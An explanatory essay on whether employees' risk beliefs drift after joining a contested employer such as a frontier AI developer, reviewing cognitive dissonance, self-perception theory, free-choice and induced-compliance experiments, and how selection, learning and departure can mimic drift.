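# Do people's beliefs about risk change after they join a contested employer?

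## What belief drift is and what can be mistaken for it

An AI safety researcher estimates a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large part of humanity or leaves people permanently without control of their future. She takes a job at a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, because she thinks its work is dangerous and hopes to make it safer from within. Two years later, a friend asks for her estimate again, and she says 8%.

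The researcher is fictional, but scientists have entered weapons laboratories, and officials have stayed in governments whose wars they opposed, for much the same reason. Her company is a contested employer, meaning an organization whose main work many informed people consider seriously harmful or dangerous. The term does not imply that the critics are right or wrong. Her 20% and her 8% are risk beliefs, which are judgements of how likely and how bad a harm is, stated as a probability where possible. The employer's view is what the organization's leaders and typical staff believe about the danger, the safeguards and the value of its taking part. Belief drift is a change in a person's beliefs after joining that their new evidence does not justify.

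A fall from 20% to 8% is therefore not drift in itself, since she may have learned things inside that warrant it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows roughly how strong that evidence would need to be. A chance of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and a chance of 8% is odds of 1 to 11.5. To justify the change, what she saw in those two years has to be about 2.9 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. If it was only 1.5 times as likely, she should have stopped at about 14%, and the last six points are drift. Drift is hard to study in large part because nobody can work out that ratio for another person's experience at work.

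### Three beliefs that can move separately

Whether she should work at the company depends on the chance of a catastrophe from any source, how good the company's safeguards are, and whether its involvement in AI makes a catastrophe less likely. To judge the last of these, she has to compare the chance of catastrophe if the company keeps building advanced AI with the chance if it stopped or had never begun.

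These three can change independently. Suppose she arrives thinking the chance of catastrophe is 20% with the company in the field and 19% without it, so she thinks her employer adds one percentage point of risk. Two years later she might still say 20% but think the figure without the company would be 23%, because a less careful rival would have taken its customers and staff. Her main estimate is the same, but she now thinks the company reduces the risk by three points. A colleague might go from 20% to 8% because of a technical result from a university, and still think the company slightly increases the risk. A survey that recorded only their estimates of the chance of catastrophe would miss her change of mind about the company and make it look as though he had changed his.

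People who move toward their employer's view of a risk may raise their estimate of it. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence public statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An engineer who joined one of these companies thinking that risk absurd, and then adopted its leaders' view, would raise her estimate. If they are sincere, the leaders of a frontier AI developer must believe that the danger is manageable enough, or their own part in it useful enough, to carry on. That belief is about safeguards and the value of taking part, so it is compatible with a high estimate of the risk.

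### Festinger's theory and Bem's rival account

The best-known reason to expect drift comes from the American psychologist Leon Festinger, who set out the theory of cognitive dissonance in a book of 1957. He divided a person's thinking into elements, which are bits of knowledge or opinion about the world, about oneself and about one's own behaviour. Two elements are dissonant if, taking those two alone, the opposite of one follows from the other. "I work for this company" and "this company is building something that may kill a great many people" make such a pair. Holding both is uncomfortable, Festinger argued, and the discomfort drives a person to get rid of it much as hunger drives a person to eat. Its strength depends on how important the elements are and on how many of the relevant ones clash:

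dissonance = weight of the clashing elements ÷ weight of all the relevant elements

Festinger proposed no unit for these weights, but invented numbers can show how the theory works. Suppose two things count against the researcher's decision to join: the danger of the company's products, with a weight of 4, and the university post she gave up, with a weight of 1. Her safety work (4), her salary (2) and her likeable colleagues (1) count in its favour. Dissonance is then 5 out of 12, or 0.42. She can reduce it by resigning. She can also persuade herself that the danger is smaller, and if its weight falls to 2, dissonance falls to 3 out of 10, or 0.30. Or she can leave the danger alone and find a new reason for being there, such as that someone worse would otherwise do the work. If that reason weighs 3, dissonance falls almost as far, to 5 out of 15, or 0.33, with no change in her 20% estimate.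 Finally, she can decide that the whole matter is less important than she used to think.

When beliefs conflict, people change the one that is easiest to change. Festinger named two main reasons a belief resists change, which are that reality plainly confirms it and that other beliefs would have to change with it. Someone who joins a contested employer cannot convince herself that she does not work there. She can more easily revise her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened. Her opinion of how the world would look without her employer is even easier to revise, since nobody can observe that world.

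A hard choice, on this account, produces dissonance almost every time. Before deciding, a person is in conflict and gathers information fairly evenly. Once she has committed herself, the good points of the option she turned down and the bad points of the one she took both clash with what she has done. Festinger predicted that the chosen option would rise in her estimation and the rejected one fall, and that the effect would be larger for important decisions and for close ones. He also expected her to start seeking out information that favours her choice and avoiding the rest. (Psychologists call the rise and fall the spreading of alternatives, and measuring it in the laboratory has turned out to be harder than it looks.)

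Festinger applied the idea to jobs. A factory worker who becomes a foreman gives orders instead of taking them, and many of his new actions clash with opinions he formed on the shop floor. Festinger expected him to adopt the opinions of other foremen quite quickly and to see less of his old workmates. He granted that the foreman is also influenced by what people expect of him and by the company he keeps, but added that he seeks out that influence because it relieves the discomfort of the clash. Festinger offered this as conjecture in a closing chapter, among other suggestions for which he had no data.

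However, the foreman is an imperfect model for the researcher, who joined because of the danger. Her belief that the danger is great is consistent with "I am here to make this safer". The beliefs that clash with her job are that the safeguards are poor and that the company makes things worse. If dissonance were the only force acting on her, those two beliefs would probably soften first, and her 20% estimate might hold for years. The pressure to lower a risk estimate would be greatest on an employee who works on making the models more capable and has no safety role to point to.

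Another American psychologist, Daryl Bem, offered a rival account in the 1960s that doesn't depend on discomfort. According to his self-perception theory, people often infer their own attitudes from what they do, as an onlooker would. They do this when their inner evidence is "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable" (Bem, quoted in Greenwald, 1975). On this account, when the researcher's friend asks, she has no settled figure in mind. She notices that she has gone to the office every weekday for two years and sleeps well, and concludes that she must not think the danger is very great.

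Both theories lead to the same 8%, which makes them hard to tell apart, but Greenwald describes one case where their predictions differ. If people are reminded of their original attitude, dissonance theory implies more change, because the conflict is now obvious to them, while self-perception theory implies less, because people who can recall what they thought don't need to infer it. So if Bem is right, writing down an estimate and the reasons for it before taking such a job should protect the estimate. If Festinger is right, the same note could add to the pressure to change it, though the writer could still see afterwards how far she had moved.

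### The doomsday group of 1954

Many people know dissonance theory through *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), in which Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that she received messages from extraterrestrials. She predicted a great flood for 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucer before it. The researchers and their paid observers joined the group under false pretences. According to the book, when neither the saucer nor the flood came, the committed members kept their beliefs and began to seek converts, though they had previously avoided publicity.

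*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compared the book with Festinger's papers, some of which had only recently been opened to readers. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted flood, through magazine articles, letters to editors and talks with visitors. Afterwards it dissolved. Within about a year Martin told a magazine that she had never really expected a physical pick-up, and her many later writings leave the prophecy out. The researchers had also influenced events. Members revered one of them, Riecken, as "Brother Henry". On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then returned and announced that his doubts had gone. It was only after this that she wrote the message saying the group's goodness had averted the flood.

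Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false. His own evidence supports a slightly milder verdict, since he grants that belief lasted for some days and found no record that Charles and Lillian Laughead, Martin's chief followers, ever formally recanted. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO belief, objected in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure, and he doubted that flaws in the study do much harm to the concept of dissonance. Kelly's paper addresses the point about UFOs by arguing that the book was meant to show that people keep a specific belief after events refute it, whereas a general belief in visitors from space was common in those circles before Martin and after her.

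Psychologists who work on dissonance were not persuaded. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, reply that the theory rests on thousands of later experiments, and that Festinger never predicted that belief would always intensify or that it would last. They are defending their own field, but they are right that a theory can survive the loss of its most famous example if better evidence supports it. Whether it does depends on the experiments. The loss matters even less for the researcher at the AI company, because she is living with a choice she made and faces nothing as clear as the doomsday group's refuted prediction.

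### Seven ways a gap can open

Suppose a survey finds that staff at AI developers put the chance of catastrophe at 8% on average, while similar researchers elsewhere put it at 20%. Belief drift is one of several possible explanations for this gap, and more than one may apply.

| Explanation | How it opens a gap | Is it drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection at hire | People who already agreed with the employer were likelier to apply and to get an offer | No |
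| Learning | Staff see models, test results and safeguards that outsiders do not, and revise their beliefs to fit | No |
| Dissonance reduction | Staff revise a belief that clashes with the job they took | Yes |
| Influence of colleagues | Staff pick up the opinions of people they like and respect | In part, since colleagues also pass on real information |
| Money and status | Pay, shares and standing give staff a reason to want the danger to be small | Yes |
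| Selective departure | The most worried people leave | No |
| Guarded speech | Staff voice less worry than they feel, out of loyalty, caution or a duty of confidence | No |

Learning is harder to separate from drift than the table suggests. An employee may respond sensibly to everything she sees and still end up wrong if that is a favourable sample, such as the demonstrations that worked or the objections that someone has already answered. To the extent that she forgets to allow for how the evidence reached her, her estimate changes more than the evidence justifies.

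Self-interest and dissonance could both lead an employee to change her mind about risk, but they predict opposite effects of salary. In Festinger's theory, a large salary is a good reason for doing a job one has doubts about, so it lowers dissonance and gives the well-paid employee less need to change her mind than the badly paid one. If simple self-interest were the cause, one would expect the well-paid employee to have more reason to change her mind.

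Selective departure can look exactly like drift. For example, ten people might join a company in the same month. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 15, 15, 35, 50 and 60%, which average 20%. Over two years the three most worried resign, and the estimates of the seven who remain average just under 8%. These averages match the fictional researcher's figures, but none of the ten has changed their mind. If the company then fills the vacancies with three people who each say 5%, selection at hire lowers the average further, to 7%.

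The same arithmetic can also hide drift. Suppose the three least worried people leave, perhaps to start their own companies. The other seven originally averaged 27%. If each of them has since cut their estimate by a quarter, the survey average is about 20%, the same as two years before, even though everyone who stayed is now less worried.

To separate these explanations, a study would have to begin before anyone applied. Researchers would ask a large number of potential applicants about all three beliefs, in private and as probabilities where possible, and repeat the questions for years afterwards, including with those who quit. Keeping the leavers in the data prevents selective departure from being mistaken for a change in belief. To account for selection at hire, researchers would also need a comparison group, either applicants the employer narrowly rejected or, better, equally qualified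 candidates who lost a hiring lottery. Without a comparison group, they could not distinguish a change caused by joining from one that occurred across the whole field in the same years.

Questioning recruits between signing a contract and starting work can also help rule out some explanations. At that point a recruit has chosen the job but has not seen confidential test results or worked with her new colleagues. If her estimate of the risk falls in those weeks, and the estimates of rejected applicants do not, neither inside knowledge nor colleagues' influence can be the cause. Dissonance and the money she now expects are then both plausible explanations. Comparing otherwise similar recruits on different pay would help distinguish the two, because they predict opposite effects of pay. Randomly assigning recruits to teams with different views would show how much colleagues contribute.

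To check for guarded speech, researchers can use a test Festinger described for telling outward compliance from a real change of opinion. They ask again, either under a guarantee of anonymity or after the source of pressure has gone. Anonymity gives the clearer result, because a former employee whose estimate rises from 8% back to 20% may have believed 20% all along and hidden it, or may have truly come to believe 8% and then stopped believing it once there was no job to justify.

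Learning is the hardest to isolate. If the employer released the material that staff have seen, researchers could show it to independent experts and measure how much their beliefs change. Otherwise, researchers could ask staff and outsiders to forecast events whose outcomes will be known within a year or two, such as whether a given safeguard will withstand outside attack, and score the answers. Staff who had learned something should forecast more accurately than the outsiders, while staff who had only drifted should be more confident in the safeguard but no more accurate.

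## How people rate two options before and after choosing one

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested Festinger's prediction that choosing between options widens the gap between people's ratings of them. Most of these tests have used small decisions, such as which of two posters to take home. In the usual design, called the free-choice paradigm, people rate a set of things, choose between two of them and then rate the whole set again.

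### Brehm's household goods

Brehm reported the first such experiment in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956). As a doctoral student of Festinger's at the University of Minnesota, he recruited 225 women from introductory psychology classes there. He told them that they were doing consumer research for several manufacturers and would receive a product as payment. Each woman inspected eight articles worth $15 to $30, including a toaster, a desk lamp, a stopwatch and a portable radio, then rated how desirable each was to her, from 1 (not at all) to 8 (extremely).

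Brehm offered each woman a choice of two articles. He said he had drawn the pair at random, but he had picked it using her ratings. One was always something she liked fairly well, rated about 5, 6 or 7. The other was about a point lower for some women, which made the choice close, and two or three points lower for others. Brehm then boxed the article each woman chose, tied it with string and put it with her belongings. She read short reports on four of the articles, each with a few good points and a few bad ones, and rated all eight again with the articles out of sight. For about half of the women, the four reports included ones on the two articles they had chosen between.

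The changes in the table allow for the tendency of very high and very low ratings to be less extreme the second time.

| Choice | Chosen article | Rejected article | Total spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, no reports on the pair | +0.26 | −0.66 | 0.92 |
| Distant, no reports on the pair | +0.38 | −0.24 | 0.62 |
| Close, with reports on the pair | +0.38 | −0.41 | 0.79 |
| Distant, with reports on the pair | +0.11 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

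After the women chose, their ratings of the two articles moved apart, and more so when the choice had been close, as Festinger had predicted. Among women who read no reports on their pair, however, the difference between close and distant choices was small enough to be due to chance. Brehm had also expected the reports to widen the gap by giving the women material to justify their choice, but they did not.

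Another 30 women received an article as a gift without choosing it. On average their rating of it did not change, so owning an article was not enough to make it more attractive. Brehm also accidentally gave 30 women a choice between similar articles, such as the toaster and the sandwich grill. When the choice was close, these women were more likely to report feeling torn, but their ratings of the two articles were less likely to move apart. That fits dissonance theory, because someone who takes the toaster over the grill gives up very little that the toaster doesn't offer. However, only 11 of the 30 had a close choice.

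### Bets at the racetrack and the fair

Brehm's subjects rated how much they wanted a toaster, which is a preference rather than a belief about the world. In 1968 two Canadian psychologists, Knox and Inkster, measured something closer to a belief about risk. They asked people at a racetrack how likely their horse was to win, some just before they bet and others just after. DePalma (2007), in *More On Cognitive Dissonance and Markets*, quotes a summary by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who says people were much more confident just after betting, though nothing about the horse or the race had changed.

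Last-minute thinking on the way to the betting window might explain the difference that Knox and Inkster reported. Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977), in *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, repeated the study with games of chance at the Canadian National Exhibition, where players had no past performance to consider, and found the same difference.

Both studies questioned different people before and after the choice, so some of the gap could come from selective departure on a small scale. A person waiting to bet who doubts her horse may switch to another or leave, and her doubt is then missing from the answers given after betting. Still, these are among the few experiments on choice in which people judged how likely an outcome was, and their judgements shifted in the direction that made their decision look better.

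### How ratings can spread when nobody changes her mind

For half a century, psychologists took spreading as evidence that choosing changes preferences. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that spreading would appear even if preferences never changed. They assumed only that a person's ratings reflect what she likes, with some error, and that her choices also reflect it, at least loosely. Her choice is then further evidence of what she liked all along, so it helps predict which way her next rating will move.

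An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose 100 women each rate a toaster and a lamp at 5. Fifty of them really like the toaster at 6 and the lamp at 4, and the other fifty like them the other way round, so every rating is off by one point. These preferences never change. When the women choose, 80 take the article they really prefer and 20 take the other through haste or inattention. They then rate both articles again, and this time the ratings are right on average.

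For the 80, the chosen article's rating rises from 5 to 6 and the rejected one's falls from 5 to 4, a spread of 2 points. For the 20, the chosen article's rating falls to 4 and the rejected one's rises to 6, a spread of −2 points.

average spread = (80 × 2 + 20 × (−2)) ÷ 100 = 1.2 points

An experimenter would report that the chosen article had gained 0.6 points and the rejected one had lost 0.6, and would probably attribute the changes to dissonance. Brehm's correction would not help, because it uses only the first ratings, which are all the same here.

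The result is different for a distant choice, where the first ratings are far apart. Suppose the women had rated the toaster 7 and the lamp 4, again with errors of a point, so that half of them really like the two at 8 and 3, and half at 6 and 5. All of them prefer the toaster, and if all of them choose it, nobody can tell from the choice which half a woman belongs to. The second ratings still average 7 and 4, so there is no spreading. People with fixed likings will therefore show more spreading after close choices than after distant ones, which is the pattern Brehm took as support for dissonance.

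Brehm had also left out 48 women who chose the article they had rated lower. He checked whether excluding them mattered and found that their ratings had, if anything, also moved in favour of what they chose. Chen and Risen's argument predicts this shift too, since a woman who picks the lower-rated article probably liked it more than her first rating suggested.

The same mistake can arise without any second rating. Chen and Risen discuss an experiment in which four-year-olds chose between two stickers they seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third they seemed to like just as much. The experimenters expected the children to take the rejected sticker 50% of the time if choosing made no difference. The children took it only 37% of the time, so the experimenters concluded that rejecting it had made them like it less. But three stickers can be ranked in six orders,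 and the first choice ranks above the rejected sticker in only three of them. In two of those three, the third sticker also ranks above the rejected one, so children with fixed preferences would take the rejected sticker about a third of the time.

### Subtracting what the choice reveals

To separate the two effects, Chen and Risen varied when their subjects made the choice. Eighty students at the University of Chicago ranked 15 art prints. Half then chose between the prints they had ranked 7th and 9th before ranking all the prints again. The other half ranked the prints a second time before making the same choice, which they had not known was coming. Because this second group chose last, the choice cannot have caused any spreading in their rankings.

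The students who chose first showed an average spread of 2.20 places and those who chose last showed 1.75, a difference well within what chance would produce. Chen and Risen then analysed the same data in Brehm's way, dropping anyone in the first group who chose the lower-ranked print but keeping everyone in the second. In this analysis, the effect of choosing was statistically significant.

The result may have been weak because each student made a dozen choices and knew that only one would count. In another experiment, 100 students made the critical choice knowing they would get the print they picked. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose first and 0.94 for those who chose last. If choosing had no effect, a difference that large would turn up about 6% of the time. So about half of the spread in this experiment, and four-fifths in the earlier one, was there before anyone had chosen.

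Chen and Risen had offered a proof that fixed preferences always produce positive spreading. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), the economists Alós-Ferrer and Shi disproved this with a model that meets all of Chen and Risen's assumptions but in which the spread can be negative. The proof relies on the unstated assumption that two articles rated a point apart the first time will, on average, be a point apart the second time. But part of a measured gap is usually error that the second rating won't repeat, so the gap tends to shrink, which can offset the spreading.

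Alós-Ferrer and Shi concede that the free-choice paradigm is flawed and that the theorem holds when the two first ratings are equal, as in the example above. But they argue that if the error can go either way, decades of consistently positive results must still reflect something real. An error that can go either way may still go the same way nearly every time, which weakens their defence. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated 10,000 experiments in which people had fixed preferences and made ordinary random errors. Close choices produced clear spreading and easy ones almost none. When both options were attractive, most of the spread came from a fall in the rejected option's rating. Similarly, in Brehm's close choices, the rejected article's rating fell by 0.66 and the chosen one's rose by 0.26.

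### How large the effect is after correction

Other researchers have avoided the problem by using choices that carry no information about what people like. In an experiment by Sharot (2010), people believed that they were choosing between two holiday destinations whose names flashed up too briefly to read. The screen actually showed nonsense letters, and the destinations people thought they had chosen were assigned to them. They later rated those destinations higher than before, but their ratings did not rise for destinations that a computer had openly picked for them. Izuma and Murayama point out that the effect reaches the usual threshold for significance only on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient.

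Johansson (2013) tricked people into believing they had picked a face they had actually turned down. When they chose again, they picked the rejected faces more often, and they also rated those faces as more attractive when they saw them alone. This result is especially hard to explain by Chen and Risen's problem, because these people had preferred the other face, so whatever their first choice revealed should have pushed the later ratings the other way.

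Psychologists usually state the size of such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. Izuma and Murayama pooled the four corrected experiments they considered sound and found an effect of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier review of uncorrected studies had found 0.61. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found 0.40 (interval 0.32 to 0.49).

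An effect of 0.40 means that a random person who had chosen would show a larger spread than a random person from a comparison group about 61% of the time, against 50% if choosing did nothing. Enisman and colleagues found no sign that unpublished failures had inflated the figure. Tests for this can miss a lot, and the studies averaged only about 50 people each, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller, though it is unlikely to be zero. Choosing seems to change how much people like things, by perhaps two-thirds as much as psychologists believed before 2010.

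### Whether choosing is what does it

Even a real effect may not come from the act of choosing. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) tested the simplest version of the idea, that merely picking something makes people favour it later. They registered their plan in advance and used choices that paid real money. A typical lottery gave a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Some participants first chose between each such lottery and a plainly worse one, for example one with the same prizes but a smaller chance of the larger prize, so they took the original. Others were first offered a plainly better alternative, so they turned the original down. Then everyone chose between the original lottery and a new one that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse, such as a 38% chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70.

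Each participant made eight of these later choices. Those who had previously picked the original lotteries chose them 6.05 times on average, compared with 6.02 times for those who had previously rejected them. The main analysis included 586 people, a large sample for the field, and showed no effect of the earlier choice.

This is strong evidence against the idea that people automatically like whatever they have picked, but much weaker evidence against dissonance. As Alós-Ferrer and Granic recognise, their participants took the better of two lotteries, so they had nothing to regret and did not need to explain away the good points of the worse one. The experiment also measured later choices, whereas most of the studies that Enisman and colleagues pooled measured ratings, and a small change in a rating may not be enough to change a choice.

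The change may also begin before the decision. In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, Lee and Holyoak (2023) had 178 people rate 100 snacks on a 100-point scale, choose between 50 pairs and then rate all the snacks again. Some of them also rated both snacks in a pair while they were deciding. During the decision, the gap between the chosen and rejected snacks grew by 4.0 points among people who rated the two snacks and then clicked on one, and by 6.5 points among people who chose through the ratings themselves. By the final ratings, the gap was about 2 points wider than it had been at the start.

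Lee and Holyoak conclude that people work out what they want while they deliberate and exaggerate the difference between the options to make the decision easier, and that the exaggeration partly fades afterwards. People whose ratings moved further apart while deciding also decided faster and with more confidence. Some of the temporary gap may only reflect how people use a slider when it also records their choice, which would explain why the gap was larger in the group who chose that way. The timing is still hard to reconcile with Festinger's view that the ratings start to spread only after the decision.

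A person who thinks harder about two options and ends with a more accurate view of them has learned something, even if she received no new facts, and that change should not count as drift. In Lee and Holyoak's experiment, people's later ratings matched their choices better than their first ratings did. Only the exaggeration looks like bias, and much of it had disappeared by the end of the session.

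### What carries over to a job offer

The researcher's decision to join an AI developer is more like the close choices in these experiments than the lotteries. She found it hard, and she had to give up a university post with real advantages. In Chen and Risen's work, the effect was larger when students knew they would get what they chose, which at least fits the idea that it grows when a choice has consequences. On this evidence, she will probably come to like the company a little more, and the university a little less, than when she started weighing them up. Some of that change may happen before she signs, and a survey that first questioned her between signing and starting work would miss that part.

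These results are much weaker evidence that a new employee will lower her estimate of catastrophe than that she will grow to like her employer. A snack rating reports a person's own taste, so no outside fact could prove it wrong. Her 20% estimate of catastrophe is a claim about the world, which colleagues can dispute and evidence can bear on. She can also grow fonder of the job because of the salary or the people without changing her beliefs about risk. An effect of 0.40 standard deviations in ratings of posters and snacks therefore can't be converted into percentage points of risk.

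The racetrack studies suggest that a stated probability can change too, but a bettor's horse wins or loses within minutes, so nobody knows whether her extra confidence would have lasted through a year of thinking about it. Most of the other experiments also lasted less than an hour. Izuma and Murayama describe one that questioned people again after three years. It found that choosing had an effect on the first day, but it did not report a significant difference from the comparison condition three years later.

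An experiment on voting is closer to the case of an employee adopting an employer's view. Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, asked Americans to vote for one of two invented candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. The candidates then revealed opposite positions on abortion, immigration or trade, which the experimenters had assigned at random. On a scale from 1 to 100, where higher numbers meant more agreement with the right-wing position, the median answer was 56 among people whose candidate held that position and 39 among those whose candidate held the left-wing one. Because the positions were assigned at random, the votes could not have revealed what the 953 voters already thought about these issues.

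Participants had moved toward the opinions of a candidate they had picked for liking cats, on an issue that played no part in their choice. The difference was large among Republicans (82 against 49.5) but too small among Democrats to rule out chance. However, participants answered seconds after voting, on a slider with a tick under their candidate's face, and the question asked how far they agreed with their candidate. Some may have been showing loyalty rather than reporting a changed opinion.

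Chen and Risen's problem applies most directly here, because it can mislead anyone who studies real recruits. Suppose two candidates for a safety job both put the chance of catastrophe at 20% when they apply. On a typical day one would say 15% and the other 25%, but each happened to answer on an unusual day. The one who usually says 15% finds the company easier to accept and joins, and the other declines. A year later they say 15% and 25%. Joining seems to have lowered one estimate and declining to have raised the other, but neither person has changed her mind. If worry draws people to the job instead, the error runs the other way and could hide a real change in belief. A hiring lottery would prevent the error. Where an employer won't agree to one, researchers can use Chen and Risen's control and ask every candidate twice before any offers go out. The job can't have caused any gap that opens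 between future joiners and future decliners from the first answer to the second.

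## What happens to people assigned a side to argue

Employees often have to speak for their employer. The researcher at the AI developer may help write a public account of the company's safeguards, answer a regulator's questions about them, or explain to a doubtful job candidate why the company builds such systems at all. Although she chose the job, she didn't choose each of these positions, and she may privately disagree with some of them. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on people in a similar situation, who argue for a side they were assigned or make judgements on its behalf.

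### One dollar or twenty

The oldest of these methods is induced compliance, in which an experimenter leads people to argue or act against their own view and then measures that view. In the best-known example, *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959), male students at Stanford University did an hour of deliberately tedious work. They spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and emptying it again, and half an hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time.

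The experimenter then claimed to be studying whether people work differently if someone tells them beforehand that the tasks are fun. He said the assistant who usually told them this had not come in, and offered to pay the student to tell a young woman in the waiting room, who secretly worked for the experimenters, that the tasks had been enjoyable. Some students received $1 and others $20, while a control group was never asked. Afterwards an interviewer who seemed unconnected with the experiment asked each student to rate how interesting the tasks were, from −5 to +5.

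The control group rated the tasks −0.45 on average. Students paid $20 rated them −0.05, and students paid $1 rated them +1.35. Festinger's theory predicts this order because a student who lied for only $1 has a weaker excuse, and so more reason to decide that the tasks weren't so bad. If simple self-interest explained the change, the $20 group would have changed more.

This experiment is an important part of the case that high pay reduces drift, but it is not strong evidence. Each group had only 20 students. Festinger and Carlsmith also dropped 11 of their original 71, including some who told the woman the truth, refused the money or suspected a trick. Seven of the 11 came from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Students who wouldn't call a dull task exciting may have found it especially dull, so excluding them can raise the average of those who remain. If all 11 had rated the tasks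 at −0.45, the control group's average, the gap between the two paid groups would shrink from 1.40 points to 1.00. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly 8% of the time, compared with 3% for the published gap.

Festinger and Carlsmith also considered a rival explanation. The psychologists Janis and King had found that people who improvise a speech for a view they reject move further toward that view than people who only listen to the speech or read out a prepared one. Janis and King thought the speakers had convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments, a process now called self-persuasion. If the students paid $1 had argued harder, self-persuasion could explain their higher ratings.

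To check, Festinger and Carlsmith secretly recorded the conversations and had two people rate them without knowing what each student had earned. The $20 group scored slightly higher on all five ratings, including persuasiveness, so self-persuasion probably did not cause the difference in attitude between the two groups. The recordings provide little evidence about how powerful self-persuasion is in general, because the students talked for only about two minutes and worked from a list of six phrases, such as "it was exciting".

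### The essay experiment in 39 laboratories

Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of money. They told some people to write an essay against their own view, and asked others to write one but reminded them that they could refuse. According to the version of dissonance theory that developed alongside these experiments, people who had no choice can blame the experimenter, so they have little reason to change their minds.

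In 1983 Croyle and Cooper ran an experiment of this kind with 30 students who opposed a ban on alcohol on their campus. Ten freely agreed to argue for the ban, ten were told to argue for it, and ten freely agreed to argue against it. Those who had freely argued for the ban changed their attitude the most. They differed from the other two groups by 2.40 standard deviations, so a random student from that group would have changed more than a random student from the other two about 95% of the time. Effects this large are rare in psychology, and with only ten students in each group, much of this one was probably due to chance.

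Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the experiment, with changes meant to improve it, in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024). They recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries and analysed the answers of 3,822, after excluding those who had guessed the purpose and some others. At almost every site, students read that a university committee was considering a large rise in tuition fees, and that it had enough arguments against the rise and now wanted some in favour.

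Two of the three groups had up to five minutes to write arguments for higher fees. In one, the experimenter reminded each student that taking part was voluntary, asked whether she was willing, and had her sign a form. In the other, the experimenter told each student to begin. Students in the third group also heard that they could refuse, but they wrote about other topics the committee might look into. Most students had given their opinion of a fee rise at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure change as well as final attitudes. The table's scales all run from 1 to 9, and a higher attitude score means more support for the rise.

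| Group | Felt freedom to decline | Attitude afterwards | Change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| For higher fees, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| For higher fees, on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Other topics, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Freedom to refuse had almost no effect on students' final attitudes (−0.03 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.04) or on how much their attitudes changed (0.02, −0.07 to 0.11). But students who freely argued for the fee rise ended 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to it than those who wrote about other topics (0.18 to 0.34), and their attitudes changed by 0.31 more (0.22 to 0.41).

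Arguing for higher fees had a small effect on students' views. Their average rating rose from 1.6 to 2.6, which is still firm opposition. Students who never wrote about fees showed nearly half that increase, perhaps because answers that start so close to the bottom of a scale have little room to fall. Arguing for higher fees accounts for the remaining half a point.

Earlier experimenters usually dropped students who refused to write the essay or who slipped in arguments for their own side. These students are likely to have the strongest views, so removing them is a form of selective departure and can create an effect by itself. Vaidis and colleagues kept them in the main analysis and found much the same results when they repeated the analysis without them.

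Students who argued for higher fees said they felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other topics, as dissonance theory predicts. But among the students who had freely agreed to argue for the rise, those who reported more discomfort ended up less favourable to it. If they had changed their minds to escape the discomfort, we would expect the opposite. This evidence is not decisive, because students described their feelings after stating their opinion, when a change of mind might already have brought relief. A student with strong feelings about fees is also likely to dislike the task and keep her view.

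Vaidis and colleagues also treat the discomfort as evidence against Bem's self-perception theory, which does not involve discomfort. That seems premature, because a student can dislike writing an essay and still infer her attitude from having written it, or find one of her own arguments better than she expected.

### The dispute over how free the students felt

The psychologists Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones, who later answered Kelly's criticism of the doomsday study, objected that the students who wrote on instruction had still felt fairly free. These students rated their freedom at 4.44 on average, which is close to the middle of the scale and higher than in most earlier experiments. If they felt responsible for their essays, they may have felt dissonance too, and the theory would then predict no difference between the two groups.

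Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the same data by how free each student said she had felt, instead of by what the experimenter had told her. Among students who wrote for higher fees, only those who said they had felt very free moved toward that position. Pauer and colleagues conclude that choice matters after all.

Ten members of the replication team responded to both criticisms in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). They collected ratings of felt freedom from earlier experiments and found nine studies in which the low-choice group had felt even freer than the replication's low-choice group. The researchers who ran those nine studies had still interpreted their results as support for dissonance theory. Sleegers and colleagues also point out that Pauer's finding is a correlation, and that students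 with firm opinions may both feel less free to write against those opinions and be less likely to change them.

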